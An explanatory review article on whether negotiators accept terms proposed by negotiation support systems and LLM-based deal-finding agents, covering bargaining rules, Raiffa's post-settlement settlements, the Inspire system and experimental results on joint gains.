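# Do People Accept Agreements Proposed by Machines? The Record from Negotiation Support Systems to AI Agents

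## How a computer finds an agreement to propose

A negotiation support system is software that helps the parties to a negotiation state their preferences, compare offers, communicate or find better terms. Researchers have built such systems since the early 1980s, mostly in universities and mostly for teaching and experiments. A group decision support system is similar, but it serves people who share a task, such as a committee, and helps them gather ideas, discuss, rank and vote. Some negotiation software also works out a complete set of terms, called a machine-proposed agreement, and presents it to the parties, who may accept or refuse. Researchers have studied whether people accept such proposals for about forty years. The question now arises again with deal-finding agents, which are AI systems built on large language models that look for terms acceptable to several parties, working either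 neutrally or for one side.

*LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (Yang and Nyarko, 2026) traces poor agreements to two causes. Negotiators hide what they want because openness benefits both sides, but only the side that opens up risks being exploited. They also search badly, and tend to assume that whatever the other side wants must be bad for them. The paper cites a review of 32 experiments in which the two sides sometimes wanted the same outcome on an issue; in one agreement out of five, they failed to settle on it. A program that receives both sides' preferences in confidence could avoid both problems, since neither side has to reveal its preferences to the other and the program needs only arithmetic to search for an agreement.

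### Issues, packages and scores

The program needs the negotiation described as a list of issues the parties must settle, each with a few options. A package is a choice of one option for every issue. Each party gives every issue a weight according to how much it cares about it, and the program uses these weights to add up what a package gives that party on each issue. The total is the party's score for the package. Economists call this scoring rule a utility function.

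Suppose a buyer and a seller must agree on price, delivery and payment. Each issue can be settled the buyer's way, the seller's way or at the midpoint, so there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 possible packages. Each party divides 100 points among the issues according to how much they matter to it. The buyer needs the goods soon and gives price 30 points, delivery 60 and payment 10. The seller cares most about money and gives price 60, delivery 10 and payment 30. A party earns all of an issue's points if the issue goes its way, half at the midpoint and none otherwise.

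Two people in a hurry would probably split everything in half, giving each of them 50 points. A different division could give both of them considerably more.

| Package | Price | Delivery | Payment | Buyer's score | Seller's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All midpoints | midpoint | midpoint | midpoint | 50 | 50 |
| A | seller | buyer | seller | 60 | 90 |
| B | seller | buyer | midpoint | 65 | 75 |
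| C | midpoint | buyer | seller | 75 | 60 |

A Pareto improvement is a change of terms that makes at least one party better off and none worse off. Moving from the midpoints to A, B or C is a Pareto improvement. An agreement is efficient if no further Pareto improvement is possible, and A, B and C are all efficient. Giving the seller its preferred price and the buyer its preferred delivery and payment terms, worth 70 and 60, is also better for both sides than the midpoints. But this package is not efficient, because C gives the buyer five more points and leaves the seller no worse off.

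Buyer and seller disagree on every issue here, but both can gain because they weigh the issues differently. Negotiation theorists call a negotiation integrative when trades across issues can create joint gains, and distributive when it only divides a fixed amount. Most real negotiations have both aspects. In the example, moving from the midpoints to any of the three better packages is integrative. Choosing among the three is distributive, because the buyer prefers C, the seller prefers A, and whatever one gains by switching comes partly from the other's loss.

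### The fallback and the choice of a rule

Efficiency alone cannot settle that choice. A package that gives the seller everything is also efficient, since any change would leave the seller worse off, but it scores 0 for the buyer and 100 for the seller, and no buyer would sign it.

Whether a buyer would sign a package depends on the buyer's fallback. Each party's fallback is what it has if the talks fail, which textbooks call the BATNA (best alternative to a negotiated agreement). If the buyer had another supplier whose terms were worth 62 points, the buyer would reject package A but could still accept package B. Suppose instead that the two parties have already agreed to the midpoints and will keep that deal unless both prefer something else. Each party's fallback is then worth 50 points, and a program that must recommend a single package needs a rule for dividing the gains above that.

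One famous rule, from the mathematician John Nash, selects the agreement with the largest product of the two parties' gains. It would select package A, which gives gains of 10 and 40, for a product of 400. Package B gives 15 and 25, for a product of 375, and package C gives 25 and 10, for a product of 250. *Individual Negotiation Support in Group DSS* (Srikanth and Jarke, 1986) includes Nash's rule in a survey of theories that designers of negotiation software could draw on.

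Another sensible rule is to make the smaller of the two parties' gains as large as possible. That gain is 10 under A, 15 under B and 10 under C, so this rule picks B.

Someone might object that the seller gains four times as much as the buyer under A. The usual defence is that the two scales have no common unit, so ten of the buyer's points may matter more to the buyer than forty of the seller's points matter to the seller. Nash's rule works without a common unit. If all the seller's scores were multiplied by ten, A would still have the largest product. But the rule about the smaller gain depends on how the scales compare. If the seller's scale ran to 25 points instead of 100, the seller's gains under A and B would be 10 and 6.25, and that rule would now pick A.

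The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule instead compares each party's gain with the most that party could gain without pushing the other below the fallback, which is 25 for the buyer and 40 for the seller. B gives each party about 60 per cent of its maximum, so this rule also selects B. Howard Raiffa, a decision theorist at Harvard, devised a rule that raises both scores from the fallback in small steps. *A metric on solutions of the bargaining problem* (2026) compares the rules of Nash, Kalai and Smorodinsky, and Raiffa, and works out how far apart the agreements they select can be.

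The recommendation depends on the parties' fallbacks as well as on the formula. If the buyer's fallback rises from 50 to 55 and the seller's stays the same, the products become 200 for A, 250 for B and 200 for C. Nash's rule then switches to B, though neither party's preferences have changed. So software that recommends one package applies a view of fairness that its designer chose before the negotiation began.

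### A second agreement after the first

In 1985 Raiffa proposed a procedure that could use such a calculation, which he called the post-settlement settlement. The parties first negotiate a deal as they normally would. A neutral third party then speaks with each side separately and in confidence to learn what it cares about, and proposes a new agreement. The new agreement replaces the old one only if every party accepts it. Weiss's *Congratulations, You Reached Agreement. Now Can You Make It Better?* describes a simpler version, in which the parties pause before carrying out the deal and ask each other whether they can improve it.

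Since the first deal stands unless everyone prefers the second, nobody can end up with a deal they consider worse. Yang and Nyarko add that having a first deal gives the parties less reason to keep secrets. For example, someone buying a web domain may need it quickly for a product launch. Before the price is fixed, the buyer hides the deadline because the seller could use it to hold out for more. Once the price is fixed, the buyer can mention the deadline safely and perhaps learn that the seller also wants to close quickly.

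Yang and Nyarko point out that a pessimist would call the procedure just another negotiation with a better fallback. The worked example gives this view some support. The two sides still have to divide the gain over the midpoints, and a party can tilt the division by misstating its weights. If the buyer told the software that its weights were 45, 50 and 5, Nash's rule would select C instead of A, and the buyer would get 75 points by its true weights instead of 60. The veto protects each side's existing deal but doesn't remove the incentive to misstate weights.

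### Software that proposes and software that connects

Many negotiation systems never propose an agreement. In *Web-based Collective Bargaining Support System*, Suarga, Yuan and colleagues (1998) use a distinction from earlier work between solution-driven systems, which suggest possible agreements, and process support systems, which help the parties from preparation to signing the contract but leave the terms to them. Their own system, built for talks between unions and management, is a process support system and suggests no terms. It gives each bargaining issue its own set of windows, one for each side's messages and one for what they have agreed. It also lets a team confer privately and keeps a record of everything.

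The information-systems researchers Lim and Benbasat divided a system into a decision aid, which evaluates and suggests alternatives, and a communication channel, which carries messages between the parties. As Suarga and colleagues summarise the theory, the decision aid should affect how close the agreement comes to efficiency and to Nash's solution, while the channel should shorten the talks and leave people more satisfied. If an experiment finds that a group with software does better than a group without it, the cause may therefore be the proposals or the orderly way people wrote to each other.

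In *A Survey of Decision Support Mechanisms for Negotiation*, Aydoğan and Jonker (2023) distinguish active support, where the system offers advice at the right moment, from passive support, where the user has to ask for it. They also distinguish analytical support, such as a display of how good an offer is, from strategic support, such as advice on what to offer next.

### Inspire, step by step

Much of the evidence on machine-proposed agreements comes from Inspire, a system that Gregory Kersten and colleagues opened to users in July 1996. It combines a decision aid with a communication channel. *Supporting International Negotiation with a WWW-Based System* (Kersten and Noronha, 1997) presents it as the first system designed to conduct negotiations on the web.

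*Negotiation Via the World Wide Web* (Kersten and Noronha, 1997) describes the system's standard case, which is a page and a half long. One user represents Itex Manufacturing, which makes bicycle parts, and the other represents Cypress Cycles, which builds mountain bikes. They negotiate over four issues: the price of the parts, delivery times, payment arrangements and terms for returning defective parts. The options combine into 180 possible packages. Users learn from the instructions which direction is better for their company (Itex should prefer a higher price, for example), but they decide for themselves how much each issue matters. Some even gave their highest rating to a middle option.

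Before any offer, Inspire has to learn each user's preferences, and it does so in three steps. The user rates the importance of the four issues, then rates the options within each issue. After that the system shows several complete packages and asks the user to rate each as a whole. It selects these few packages so that the effect of each option can be told apart from the others. Linear regression then finds the points for each option that best reproduce the user's ratings:

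rating of a package = a constant + the points for each option in it + an error

The regression minimizes the error. The system can then score all 180 packages, including the many the user never saw. The method, a form of conjoint analysis, came from research on consumer choice. It assumes that the issues do not interact. If Cypress valued fast delivery only at a low price, a simple sum could not express that preference.

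Users negotiate through the website, often over several weeks, and need not know each other's name or country. Every offer covers all four issues, and the user sees its score while putting it together. Users can attach a message to an offer or send one separately. A graph plots every offer from both sides over time, scored by the viewer's own preferences because Inspire never reveals one party's preferences to the other. Users can revise their ratings during the negotiation. The designers left out advice on what to offer next because, as Kersten and Noronha explain, strong guidance could have masked the natural behaviour they wanted to study.

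When the two sides agree, Inspire uses both sets of preferences together for the first time. It checks whether any other package would raise one party's score without lowering the other's. If none would, the negotiation is over. If one would, the deal is inefficient, and Inspire asks both users whether they want it to search for a better one. If both say yes, it shows up to five efficient alternatives, ranging from those that mainly benefit one side to those that mainly benefit the other. The users can offer one of these, write a new offer, or keep the deal they have. Most pairs in this position kept their original deal.

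So Inspire lists five agreements instead of using Nash's rule or any other formula to recommend one. Kersten and Noronha refuse to compare one person's points with another's, and they leave the division to the users, who then have to bargain again over which of the five to take.

Two people who are both trying to settle can still reach an inefficient deal. In one recorded session, a user with the login name "ldias" meant his fourth offer as a concession, and it was worse for him than his third. It was also worse for his counterpart, "misty", who concluded that he was hardening his position and hurried to accept. Inspire detected that the agreement was inefficient and showed them better packages. After one more offer from each, they reached an efficient agreement. Kersten and Noronha call such misunderstandings very common in the negotiations they observed.

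Inspire does not let users change their stated preferences after the first agreement, so any error in the original ratings carries over into its suggestions. The designers feared that a revision by one party could suddenly make the current deal efficient and end the session, bewildering the other party. Kersten and Noronha (1998) report in *Negotiation and the Web* that, to keep the process simple, they also gave users no tool for specifying a BATNA. Before the first deal, the software therefore has no information about what either side could get elsewhere.

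### From single-user programs to language models

Aydoğan and Jonker trace research on computer support for negotiation back to the 1960s. Braun, Brzostowski and colleagues, in *e-Negotiation Systems and Software Agents*, date the idea of supporting negotiators with software to the late 1970s and the first purpose-built systems to the early 1980s. Many of these early programs served one negotiator, or an analyst working for one. Suarga and colleagues cite a 1990 review of eight systems, only two of which accepted input from more than one participant. Decision Maker (1981) helped its user plan a strategy, while Policy PC (1983) and Kersten's Nego (1985) evaluated alternatives. Srikanth and Jarke describe a more ambitious design from the MEDIATOR project at New York University, in which the parties build a shared picture of the problem while each privately analyses its own position and its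 opponent's.

Networks then allowed both parties to use the same program. In 1997 Rangaswamy and Shell presented Negotiation Assistant in *Using computers to realize joint gains in negotiations*. It scored offers that the parties exchanged over a computer network. Inspire drew on it and on Nego. Other web systems of the period worked differently. Joint Gains, from around 2000, looked for changes that would benefit both parties. One Accord, which McMahon illustrates with a hypothetical environmental dispute, used mathematical optimisation. The commercial service Cybersettle dealt only with the amount of an insurance claim, so the parties could not trade a concession on one issue for a gain on another.

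In the early 2000s, the InterNeg group around Kersten began to add software agents, programs that act with some independence for their user. *Design science research approach in studying e-negotiations* (Wu, 2021) reports that Aspire added an agent to Inspire and that eAgora added one to an electronic marketplace, with features that generated and recommended offers. By 2008, *Negotiation Support and E-negotiation Systems* (Kersten and Lai, 2008), a history of the field, covered software that automates parts of a negotiation as well as software that supports it.

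These systems needed the issues and options specified in advance, in a form a program could score. Language models loosened that requirement. The Habermas Machine, published in 2024, takes the private written opinions of people who disagree and drafts a statement the group might endorse. In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (2026), a model is given both disputants' stated preferences and decides after each message whether to step in and what to say. In *Choose Your Agent* (2026), the model helps one party as an advisor, a coach or a delegate. The advisor recommends a move, the coach comments on the move the user is considering, and the delegate makes moves without asking the user.

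Yang and Nyarko returned to Raiffa's procedure. After two people have agreed on the sale of a web domain, a language model interviews each of them privately about their interests, in ordinary conversation. A second model reads the agreement and both interviews and writes a replacement, which can include terms that neither party had thought to discuss. The replacement takes effect only if both accept it. Nobody assigns weights and no program computes a score, so the parties' acceptance is the only test of whether the new terms are a Pareto improvement.

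## Three explanations of why proposals succeed or fail

Most Inspire users who had reached an inefficient deal declined to look for a better one. In the experiment by Yang and Nyarko, most pairs accepted a replacement deal written by a language model. Researchers have offered three kinds of explanation for results like these. The missed-trades view is that negotiators overlook good trades and will welcome a neutral party who finds them. The reasonable-refusal view is that people can have good reasons to turn down a deal with a higher score. The adoption view is that acceptance matters less than it seems, because hardly anyone had a reason to start using the software.

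### The missed-trades view

By the mid-1980s this was the prevailing view among negotiation theorists. Luban (1985), in *Bargaining and Compromise*, attributes it to Raiffa and to Fisher and Ury, whose *Getting to YES* was a bestseller, and contrasts it with the popular picture of negotiation as manipulation in a hostile world. Under this theory, each side should look for ways to benefit the other as well as gain from it, and should keep negotiating until no Pareto improvement remains.

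Economists have long argued that rational parties would do this unprompted if nothing prevented them. Yang and Nyarko blame the two obstacles already described, secrecy and poor search. When haggling over a price, buyers have reason to understate what they would pay, and sellers to overstate what they would accept. In some experiments, negotiators kept treating every issue as a contest even after learning that the two sides valued the issues differently. Even without this habit, searching is hard because there can be so many possible packages. Inspire's four issues gave 180, but ten issues with five options each would give almost ten million.

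This is why a trusted neutral is appealing. In *Using computers to realize joint gains in negotiations*, Rangaswamy and Shell started from a similar view of the problem and expected a structured process to help parties find the trades they miss.

But Yang and Nyarko cite theoretical work showing that a mediator's presence alone gives rational parties no reason to disclose the truth. Yang and Nyarko's argument depends on the timing that Raiffa proposed in *Post-settlement settlements* (1985), where the neutral steps in only after the parties have reached a first deal.

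The web-domain buyer with a launch deadline risks less by revealing it after signing a first deal than before. Suppose the domain is worth $5,000 to the buyer if the transfer happens this week and $4,000 if it happens next month, and the seller would accept $1,500 on either date. Before they agree, the price could be anywhere from $1,500 to $5,000, and a seller who knows about the launch will push towards the top of that range. If they have already signed at $2,500 for a transfer next month, a seller who then learns about the launch can charge at most $1,000 extra for a transfer this week. That charge could take away the buyer's whole gain from the faster transfer, but the buyer can refuse it and keep the first deal.

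Yang and Nyarko conclude that disclosure at this stage will, at worst, bring no benefit. This slightly understates the risk, because a buyer who casually asked for an earlier date without mentioning the launch might have got it free. The risk disappears if the neutral keeps the launch secret and does not change the price.

The best evidence they cite for the timing argument comes from an auction experiment by Onderstal and Yang. Suppliers bidding for a project knew which location the buyer liked best. When that location was also the cheapest for the suppliers, a supplier who mentioned it before the auction risked losing the saving because rivals could lower their bids, while a supplier who had already won could mention it and keep the saving. Winners recommended the location 94 per cent of the time after the auction, compared with 42 per cent for bidders before it. However, the price in that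 experiment could not change after the auction, whereas a post-settlement proposal can in principle change any part of the agreement.

So the objection that the second round is just another negotiation still has some force. Yang and Nyarko cite two studies in which better fallbacks did not help disclosure and may have hurt it.

The economist Richard Zeckhauser raises a deeper problem, that people may behave differently in the first round of a negotiation if they expect a second. When people have private information about what they want, some inefficient agreements may be needed to get them to reveal it honestly, and the chance to renegotiate those agreements weakens their incentive to be honest. Suppose a firm can give employees Fridays off at a cost of $20 a week. Some employees value free Fridays at $100 and others at $30, and the firm wants to charge the keen ones $90 in lower pay. They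 will admit to being keen only if those who claim not to care get no free Fridays. So the employees who value Fridays at $30 go without, although a trade at $25 would benefit both them and the firm. If a neutral third party then arranges the $25 trade, a keen employee who expects this will claim not to care, wait for the second round and save $65.

People who use a post-settlement procedure in every contract have far more chances to learn this trick than people who use it once in an experiment.

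On the missed-trades view, older systems had a disappointing record mostly because of how they were designed. Yang and Nyarko blame systems that collected preferences before the talks, when people did not yet know what they wanted, and then made them bargain again to get any improvement. If this is right, deal-finding agents that interview people after the talks and write the whole revision should do much better. People should accept most of the agents' proposals, and accept them more readily as the gains grow.

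The view would be less credible if people refused terms they currently ranked above the deal they had, or if regular users learned to hold things back for the second round. A high acceptance rate alone would be weaker support than it looks, because people may also accept a revision that adds only a few harmless clauses and no real trade.

### The reasonable-refusal view

The designers of Inspire gave users a way to improve their deals, but also defended people who turned down such improvements. Kersten and Noronha (1998) argue in *Rational Agents, Contract Curves, and Inefficient Compromises* that rational negotiators may knowingly keep an inefficient deal. Their main illustration is an invented case, though they say its reasoning matches what a trade union negotiator told them about real talks.

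A union and management are bargaining over salary and the number of widgets workers must make before a bonus starts. An analyst on the union's side finds five packages that the union likes equally well, from $5,100 with 1,200 widgets to $6,600 with 4,200. The analyst wants to offer $6,100 with 3,500 widgets. The senior negotiator prefers to offer $5,200 with 1,800, which the analyst says would be inefficient under any plausible guess about what management wants.

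The negotiator has a good reason. The union's opening demand was $7,000 with 1,200 widgets, so the offer moves visibly on both issues. It also lets the union later propose the other packages on its list, which management may like better, and appear to concede while giving up nothing. The analyst proposes adding this sort of flexibility to the union's scoring formula, but the team thinks the formula would then be too complicated to use.

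The two sides settle on $4,700 and 3,300 widgets. The analyst, who has both sides' preferences, calculates that the deal is inefficient and suggests two better ones. A member of the management team cannot see any improvement. The team's weights are an average of its members' opinions, and nobody can say whether the trade-off between widgets and salary is exactly 2.7, the figure in the analyst's model. The managers rank one of the new packages clearly above the original deal, but they cannot choose between the two new packages. The conversation with the union is similar, and the two sides keep the original deal.

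The story explains well why a small calculated gain may mean nothing to the people it is meant to benefit, but less well why they passed up a package that both sides preferred. Kersten and Noronha offer several other reasons for that.

A negotiator may decline to reopen the talks because doing so may endanger what the parties already have. Raiffa's procedure formally rules this out by keeping the old deal in force, but the right to veto a new deal does not protect the goodwill between two people who have to work together afterwards. Reopening the talks also takes time. During the original talks, a negotiator compares one package with another. Once there is a deal, the negotiator compares a slightly better package with whatever else they could do with the week. The union's negotiator, for example, had members with other problems to solve. Kersten and Noronha allow that professionals paid to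 secure the best possible deal may see it differently. They also worry that negotiators who follow a model's prescriptions become subservient to it and stop thinking creatively or trying to understand the other side.

In a 1998 letter, Korhonen, Phillips, Teich and Wallenius asked whether negotiators always prefer Pareto improvements. They suggested that fairness might matter, and that people might dislike or distrust a computer-generated outcome. In the earlier worked example, a buyer who minded that the seller gained four times as much as they did under Nash's rule could refuse the package without making a mistake.

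In a reply, Kersten and Mallory (1998), in *Rational Inefficient Compromises in Negotiation*, add that some of these considerations arise only at the moment of choice. For example, a woman who wants to be compassionate answers an analyst's questions about prices and fallbacks, but compassion comes up only when she meets her opponent. Her concessions are irrational by the analyst's formula, but people who know her would find it odd if she didn't make them. Likewise, someone who agreed to negotiate by computer may start to distrust it only when it produces a different answer after a hard negotiation. If Kersten and Mallory are right, no questionnaire filled in beforehand could fully capture what a party wants.

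Some theory also supports the view. Kersten and Noronha quote the philosopher Edward McClennen, who wrote that players who maximise their own expected utility will fail to reach efficient outcomes except in very special circumstances. In the prisoner's dilemma, the standard case, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, so both defect and end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Kersten and Noronha also report that the economist Yanis Varoufakis showed that a negotiator can profit from apparently irrational moves if the opponent is not quite certain of facing a rational person.

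These arguments explain why rational people reach poor deals, but they explain less well why people keep them. In Raiffa's procedure, both parties can commit to the better terms at the same time, so neither is tempted to defect as players in the prisoner's dilemma are. Varoufakis's point applies only if the parties will meet again and would benefit from a reputation for stubbornness.

The view has another problem, which its own defenders noticed. Korhonen and colleagues observed that outside considerations could count as extra issues, and that with those included the original deal might already have been efficient. But as Kersten and Mallory point out, any reason people give afterwards could be added as an issue, and then every deal is efficient. The view could then explain any refusal after the fact, so it can't predict which proposals people will refuse.

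Cray and Kersten (1999), in *Negotiating Inefficient Compromises*, found none of the existing explanations of refusal "wholly convincing". They also found that most Inspire users considered the scores very or extremely useful. Users who declined to look for a better deal valued them about as much as those who went ahead, so the refusals did not come from people who ignored the scores.

Some apparent refusals may arise simply because participants value the options differently from the researcher. In many experiments the researcher tells participants how many points each option is worth. *Conducting Dyadic Multiple Issue Negotiation Experiments* (Teich, Korhonen, Wallenius and colleagues, 2000) suggests that participants sometimes follow those points and sometimes follow their own values. An agreement could then look inefficient on the researcher's scale but be fine on the participants' own.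 This cannot fully explain refusals by Inspire users, who rated the options themselves.

The reasonable-refusal view is testable only if the relevant considerations are specified in advance. If the view is right, people should refuse more often when the first deal took a lot of effort, when they will deal with each other again, when the new terms divide the gain unevenly, or when accepting means more bargaining. Deal-finding agents should do well to the extent that they learn about these conditions or avoid the drawbacks, and a gain in points alone should not persuade people. Kersten and Mallory would rather have software that helps users compare options and notice their own inconsistencies than software that promotes a solution.

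The view would be less plausible if these conditions made no difference to acceptance, or if people who had refused better terms regularly said later, without new information, that they had made a mistake.

### The adoption view

People can't accept or refuse proposals from software they don't use. *Why CSCW Applications Fail*, by the computer scientist Jonathan Grudin (1988), offered a general explanation of why people don't use software made for groups (CSCW stands for computer-supported cooperative work). Its example is automatic meeting scheduling, in which a program compares everyone's electronic calendars and picks a time when everyone is free. The manager who calls the meeting benefits, but the subordinates get nothing for keeping electronic calendars they wouldn't otherwise bother with. So they don't keep them, and the program treats them as always free and schedules meetings that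 clash with their other plans.

Grudin included group decision support among the areas that had disappointed after years of investment. Companies kept building such products because the managers who made the decisions could easily imagine the benefit to people like themselves and tended to overlook the extra work for everyone else.

A second problem is that most group software is useless until nearly the whole group uses it. Grudin's *Groupware and Social Dynamics* (1994) argues that a word processor could be a great success if one customer in five likes it immediately, but a program for teams of five nurses is a disaster if it appeals to one nurse in five. Even if everyone would benefit in the end, the first users may give up before the others join.

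Group software can also ask people to reveal things they would rather keep vague. One scheduling program ranked meetings by priority and failed because people did not want to admit publicly that some of their meetings were unimportant. Negotiation software collects similar information when users enter weights, though it can keep them confidential. In another of Grudin's cases, a management group planned to use a system that would record the arguments for and against each decision. The group dropped the plan because its manager wanted it to appear united. Decision software can also interfere with private lobbying, which gives people who are good at lobbying a reason to avoid the software.

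Grudin was writing mainly about colleagues who share goals and a boss. A boss can sometimes make people adopt a system. In one organisation, voice messaging caught on only after top management removed the receptionists who had been taking messages. A buyer and a seller have no common boss. *User Acceptance of Web-Based Negotiation Support Systems* (Turel and Yuan, 2007) notes that all the parties must agree to negotiate online, and reports that people are more willing to do so if they expect the other side to agree. If three negotiators in ten were willing and they were paired at random, both sides would be willing in only nine pairs out of a hundred. Some of those pairs would still not use the software, because each side would expect the other to say no.

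The mismatch between who does the work and who benefits may also be worse in negotiation. A company's negotiator who uses a system like Inspire has to spend time rating packages, but the employer and the other side share any gain. The negotiator may get no benefit and have to explain why the first deal was not better.

But much of the software Grudin worried about has since become ordinary. Duckert and Bjørn studied two companies in 2023 and, in *Revisiting Grudin’s eight challenges for developers of groupware technologies 30 years later*, describe group software as infrastructure that people take for granted. They think the arguments about unequal benefits and critical mass still hold for new products. So these barriers can be overcome, but it may take decades, or a pandemic that forces people to work from home. A new feature has a better chance of being adopted if it is added to a program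 people already use, as Grudin advised in 1994.

If the adoption view is right, high acceptance in an experiment is weak evidence of future use, because the experimenter got both parties to use the software. Agents that advise one side should spread first, since they need nobody else's consent. Neutral agents should spread mainly where a court, an employer or an online marketplace already runs the process and can build them in. Language models make the software easier to use by replacing laborious ratings with a short conversation, but they do not give the other side a reason to join.

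It would count against the view if unrelated parties widely used neutral agents that no institution was promoting. It would also count against the view if people didn't use cheap tools that work for one person alone, because the problem would then more likely be the advice than the difficulty of getting everyone to take part.

### Where the views disagree

All three views could be partly right. Software can find a real trade, the people who refuse it can have good reasons, and the software can still fail to spread. But the views lead to different expectations on several questions.

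The first question is whether the tools produce better agreements. If they don't, the missed-trades view is wrong whether or not people accept the proposals. If they do, the next question is whether people accept a better agreement when someone shows it to them. The missed-trades view implies that they usually will, and the reasonable-refusal view implies that they often won't once they have closed a deal. Refusals could also come from bad measurement of what the parties want, so it matters whether the proposals reflect those wants and whether people are more likely to accept the ones that do.

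Groups that share a task should welcome a program's proposed answer if finding one is the hard part, but they should prefer help with the discussion if they care about reaching the answer themselves. A neutral machine can help people who distrust their opponent, but not people who distrust machines or the procedure itself. People who readily let an agent bargain for them probably care more about the terms than about having negotiated them.

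The main evidence for or against the adoption view comes from outside the laboratory. It concerns why negotiation and group software so rarely came into ordinary use, and where people use machine-proposed terms today. If organisations tried the tools and dropped them because they disliked the proposals, that supports the reasonable-refusal view. The adoption view is more likely to be right if the tools work well wherever an institution brings both sides to them and hardly exist anywhere else.

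## Do the tools produce better agreements?

Software can only recover gains that people would otherwise miss. People miss even the gains that should be easiest to find, those on issues where both sides want the same thing. For example, an employer and a recruit may both want the recruit to work from the Leeds office, but if each thinks the other prefers London, they may split the week between the two offices and both be worse off. Thompson and Hrebec (1996), in *Lose-lose agreements in interdependent decision making*, call this the lose-lose effect. The figure of one agreement in five that Yang and Nyarko cite comes from Thompson and Hrebec's meta-analysis of 32 experiments.

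Thompson and Hastie's *Social perception in negotiation* reports two studies in which most negotiators began by expecting the other party's interests to be completely opposed to their own. But Thompson and Hrebec report that people sometimes settle for less even when they realise their interests coincide.

Trades across issues are harder to spot than shared wishes, and most experiments on negotiation software test whether a program helps people find them.

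### Bargaining over engine parts

The most informative series of experiments uses a task that Jones devised for a doctoral thesis at Indiana University in 1988. A manufacturer and a supplier negotiate the unit price, quantity, first delivery date and warranty in a contract for an engine part. Each has a rival offer to fall back on. The experimenter gives each side a sheet showing how many points every option is worth to that side. The two sides weight the issues differently in the integrative version and similarly in the distributive version, where they have almost nothing to trade.

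Foroughi, Perkins and Jelassi (1995), in *An Empirical Study of an Interactive, Session-Oriented Computerized Negotiation Support System (NSS)*, gave this task to 128 business students in 64 pairs, half of which had computer support. A facilitator took every pair through the same five steps: stating their interests, describing the other side's point of view, looking for common ground, comparing possible contracts and agreeing on one. Unsupported pairs talked and wrote their proposals on a blackboard. Supported pairs could also talk, but they typed comments and proposals onto a shared screen, and each negotiator had a private decision aid.

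Users of the aid entered their own ranking of the four issues and a guess at the other side's ranking. The guess was usually informed, since the two sides had given each other strong hints at the start. The program used these rankings to estimate the other side's points. It then generated all 748 possible contracts, ranked them by the sum of the two sides' points, and showed the user the top three, which the user was free not to offer. In a second window, the user could type in any contract and see exactly what it was worth to them.

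In the integrative version, supported pairs reached an average joint score (the two sides' points added together) of 131.75, 11 per cent higher than the 118.68 for unsupported pairs. In the distributive version, the average rose by only one point, from 100.56 to 101.56, which was statistically significant but probably too small to justify buying the software. Contracts were also more balanced with support. The gap between the two sides' scores fell from 11.56 to 6.50 points in the integrative version and from 6.44 to 3.30 in the distributive one.

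But supported pairs took longer: 47 minutes instead of 28 in the integrative version, and 53 instead of 32 in the distributive version. Lim and Benbasat had predicted that an electronic channel would shorten the talks. Foroughi and colleagues attribute the delay to typing, waiting for replies and working with the aid, and allow that unfamiliar software may have caused some of it. Twenty extra minutes are trivial for a three-year supply contract, though they would matter to someone who settles dozens of small claims a day.

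Satisfaction also rose, from 5.30 to 5.63 on a seven-point scale in the integrative version and from 4.63 to 5.25 in the distributive version. The rise was larger in the distributive version, where the joint score had barely moved, so extra points can't explain it. The students may have liked the fairer division, the orderly process, or the novelty of the equipment.

The instructions favoured the software, which ranked contracts by their estimated joint score. Foroughi and colleagues told every pair to maximise that score and promised $100 to the best pair in each group. Negotiators who are paid only for their own points have less reason to give honest hints about their priorities, or to offer a contract because its joint score is high.

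Goh, Teo and colleagues (2000), in *Computer-Supported Negotiations*, removed that advantage. They adapted Jones's task for the web and paid each student according to their own score. They analysed 69 pairs after excluding three that had colluded. Partitions kept the negotiators from speaking to each other. Some pairs could only exchange text messages, while others also had an aid much like the earlier one, which again displayed the three best contracts. The table shows the results beside those from 1995.

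| | 1995, unsupported | 1995, supported | 2000, messages only | 2000, messages and aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint score, integrative | 118.7 | 131.8 | 117.8 | 129.8 |
| Joint score, distributive | 100.6 | 101.6 | 100.3 | 102.8 |
| Gap between the sides, integrative | 11.6 | 6.5 | 13.8 | 10.8 |
| Gap between the sides, distributive | 6.4 | 3.3 | 6.8 | 6.8 |

The integrative gain is almost the same in both experiments, although participants in the second were paid to pursue their own interests. This is good evidence that the first experiment's result did not depend on its instruction to cooperate.

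A high joint score is a crude measure of a good agreement, however. In the earlier buyer and seller example, packages A, B and C are all efficient, but their joint scores are 150, 140 and 135. A program that ranked them by joint score would put A first, although the buyer likes it least. Goh and colleagues therefore also measured how far each agreement lay from the nearest efficient one. In the integrative version, the average distance was 8.33 points without the aid and 1.01 with it, so pairs with the aid left very little room for improvement. Their agreements were also closer to the one that Nash's rule selects. The gap between the two sides' scores was smaller too, but the difference was not statistically significant.

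The aid seems to have helped mainly by preventing bad deals. The standard deviation of joint scores was 12.15 among pairs that had only messages and 4.51 among pairs that also had the aid. Some pairs probably find the trades without help, so a program can add little for them.

Goh and colleagues conclude that the aid did not help in distributive bargaining, but their data don't quite establish this. Pairs with the aid scored 2.5 points higher than pairs without it, which is more than the one-point difference that Foroughi and colleagues found significant. But there were only 11 pairs in each group, so the difference could easily be chance. The aid also had little room to help, because pairs without it were already within about 3.5 points of an efficient agreement.

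In a third group, Goh and colleagues let software do the bargaining. Each student set limits, such as the highest acceptable price, and a program then traded offers with the other student's program. It opened with the package its own side liked best and conceded step by step. In the integrative version, these programs averaged 113.83 points, no better than people with only messages (117.83) and clearly worse than people with the aid. Their computing power didn't help because each program calculated only its own side's total. It made concessions without taking into account which ones mattered little to its own side and a lot to the other, much as people do when they assume that all interests are opposed.

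The largest difference between supported and unsupported negotiators comes from a test of Rangaswamy and Shell's Negotiation Assistant. *Using computers to realize joint gains in negotiations* reports that 29 of 68 pairs (42.6 per cent) using the system in a simulated sale reached an integrative settlement. Among pairs who negotiated face to face or by ordinary e-mail, the abstract gives the figure as 4 of 34, or 11.1 per cent. Four of 34 is actually 11.8 per cent, and 4 of 36 would be 11.1, but the discrepancy is too small to affect the comparison. More than half of the supported pairs still missed an integrative settlement. The system also did several things at once, from scoring offers to suggesting improvements after a deal, so the comparison can't show which of them produced the difference.

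### Advice for one negotiator

*Bidding Support by the Pocket Negotiator Improves Negotiation Outcomes* (Aydoğan and Jonker, 2023) tested a system that advises only one side, whereas the engine-parts experiments gave both sides the same help. Eighty students each played a job applicant negotiating with a computer program, which played the employer, over salary, working hours, days at home, a lease car, a permanent contract and career development. Each student negotiated the same job twice, once with support and once without, and about half started with support.

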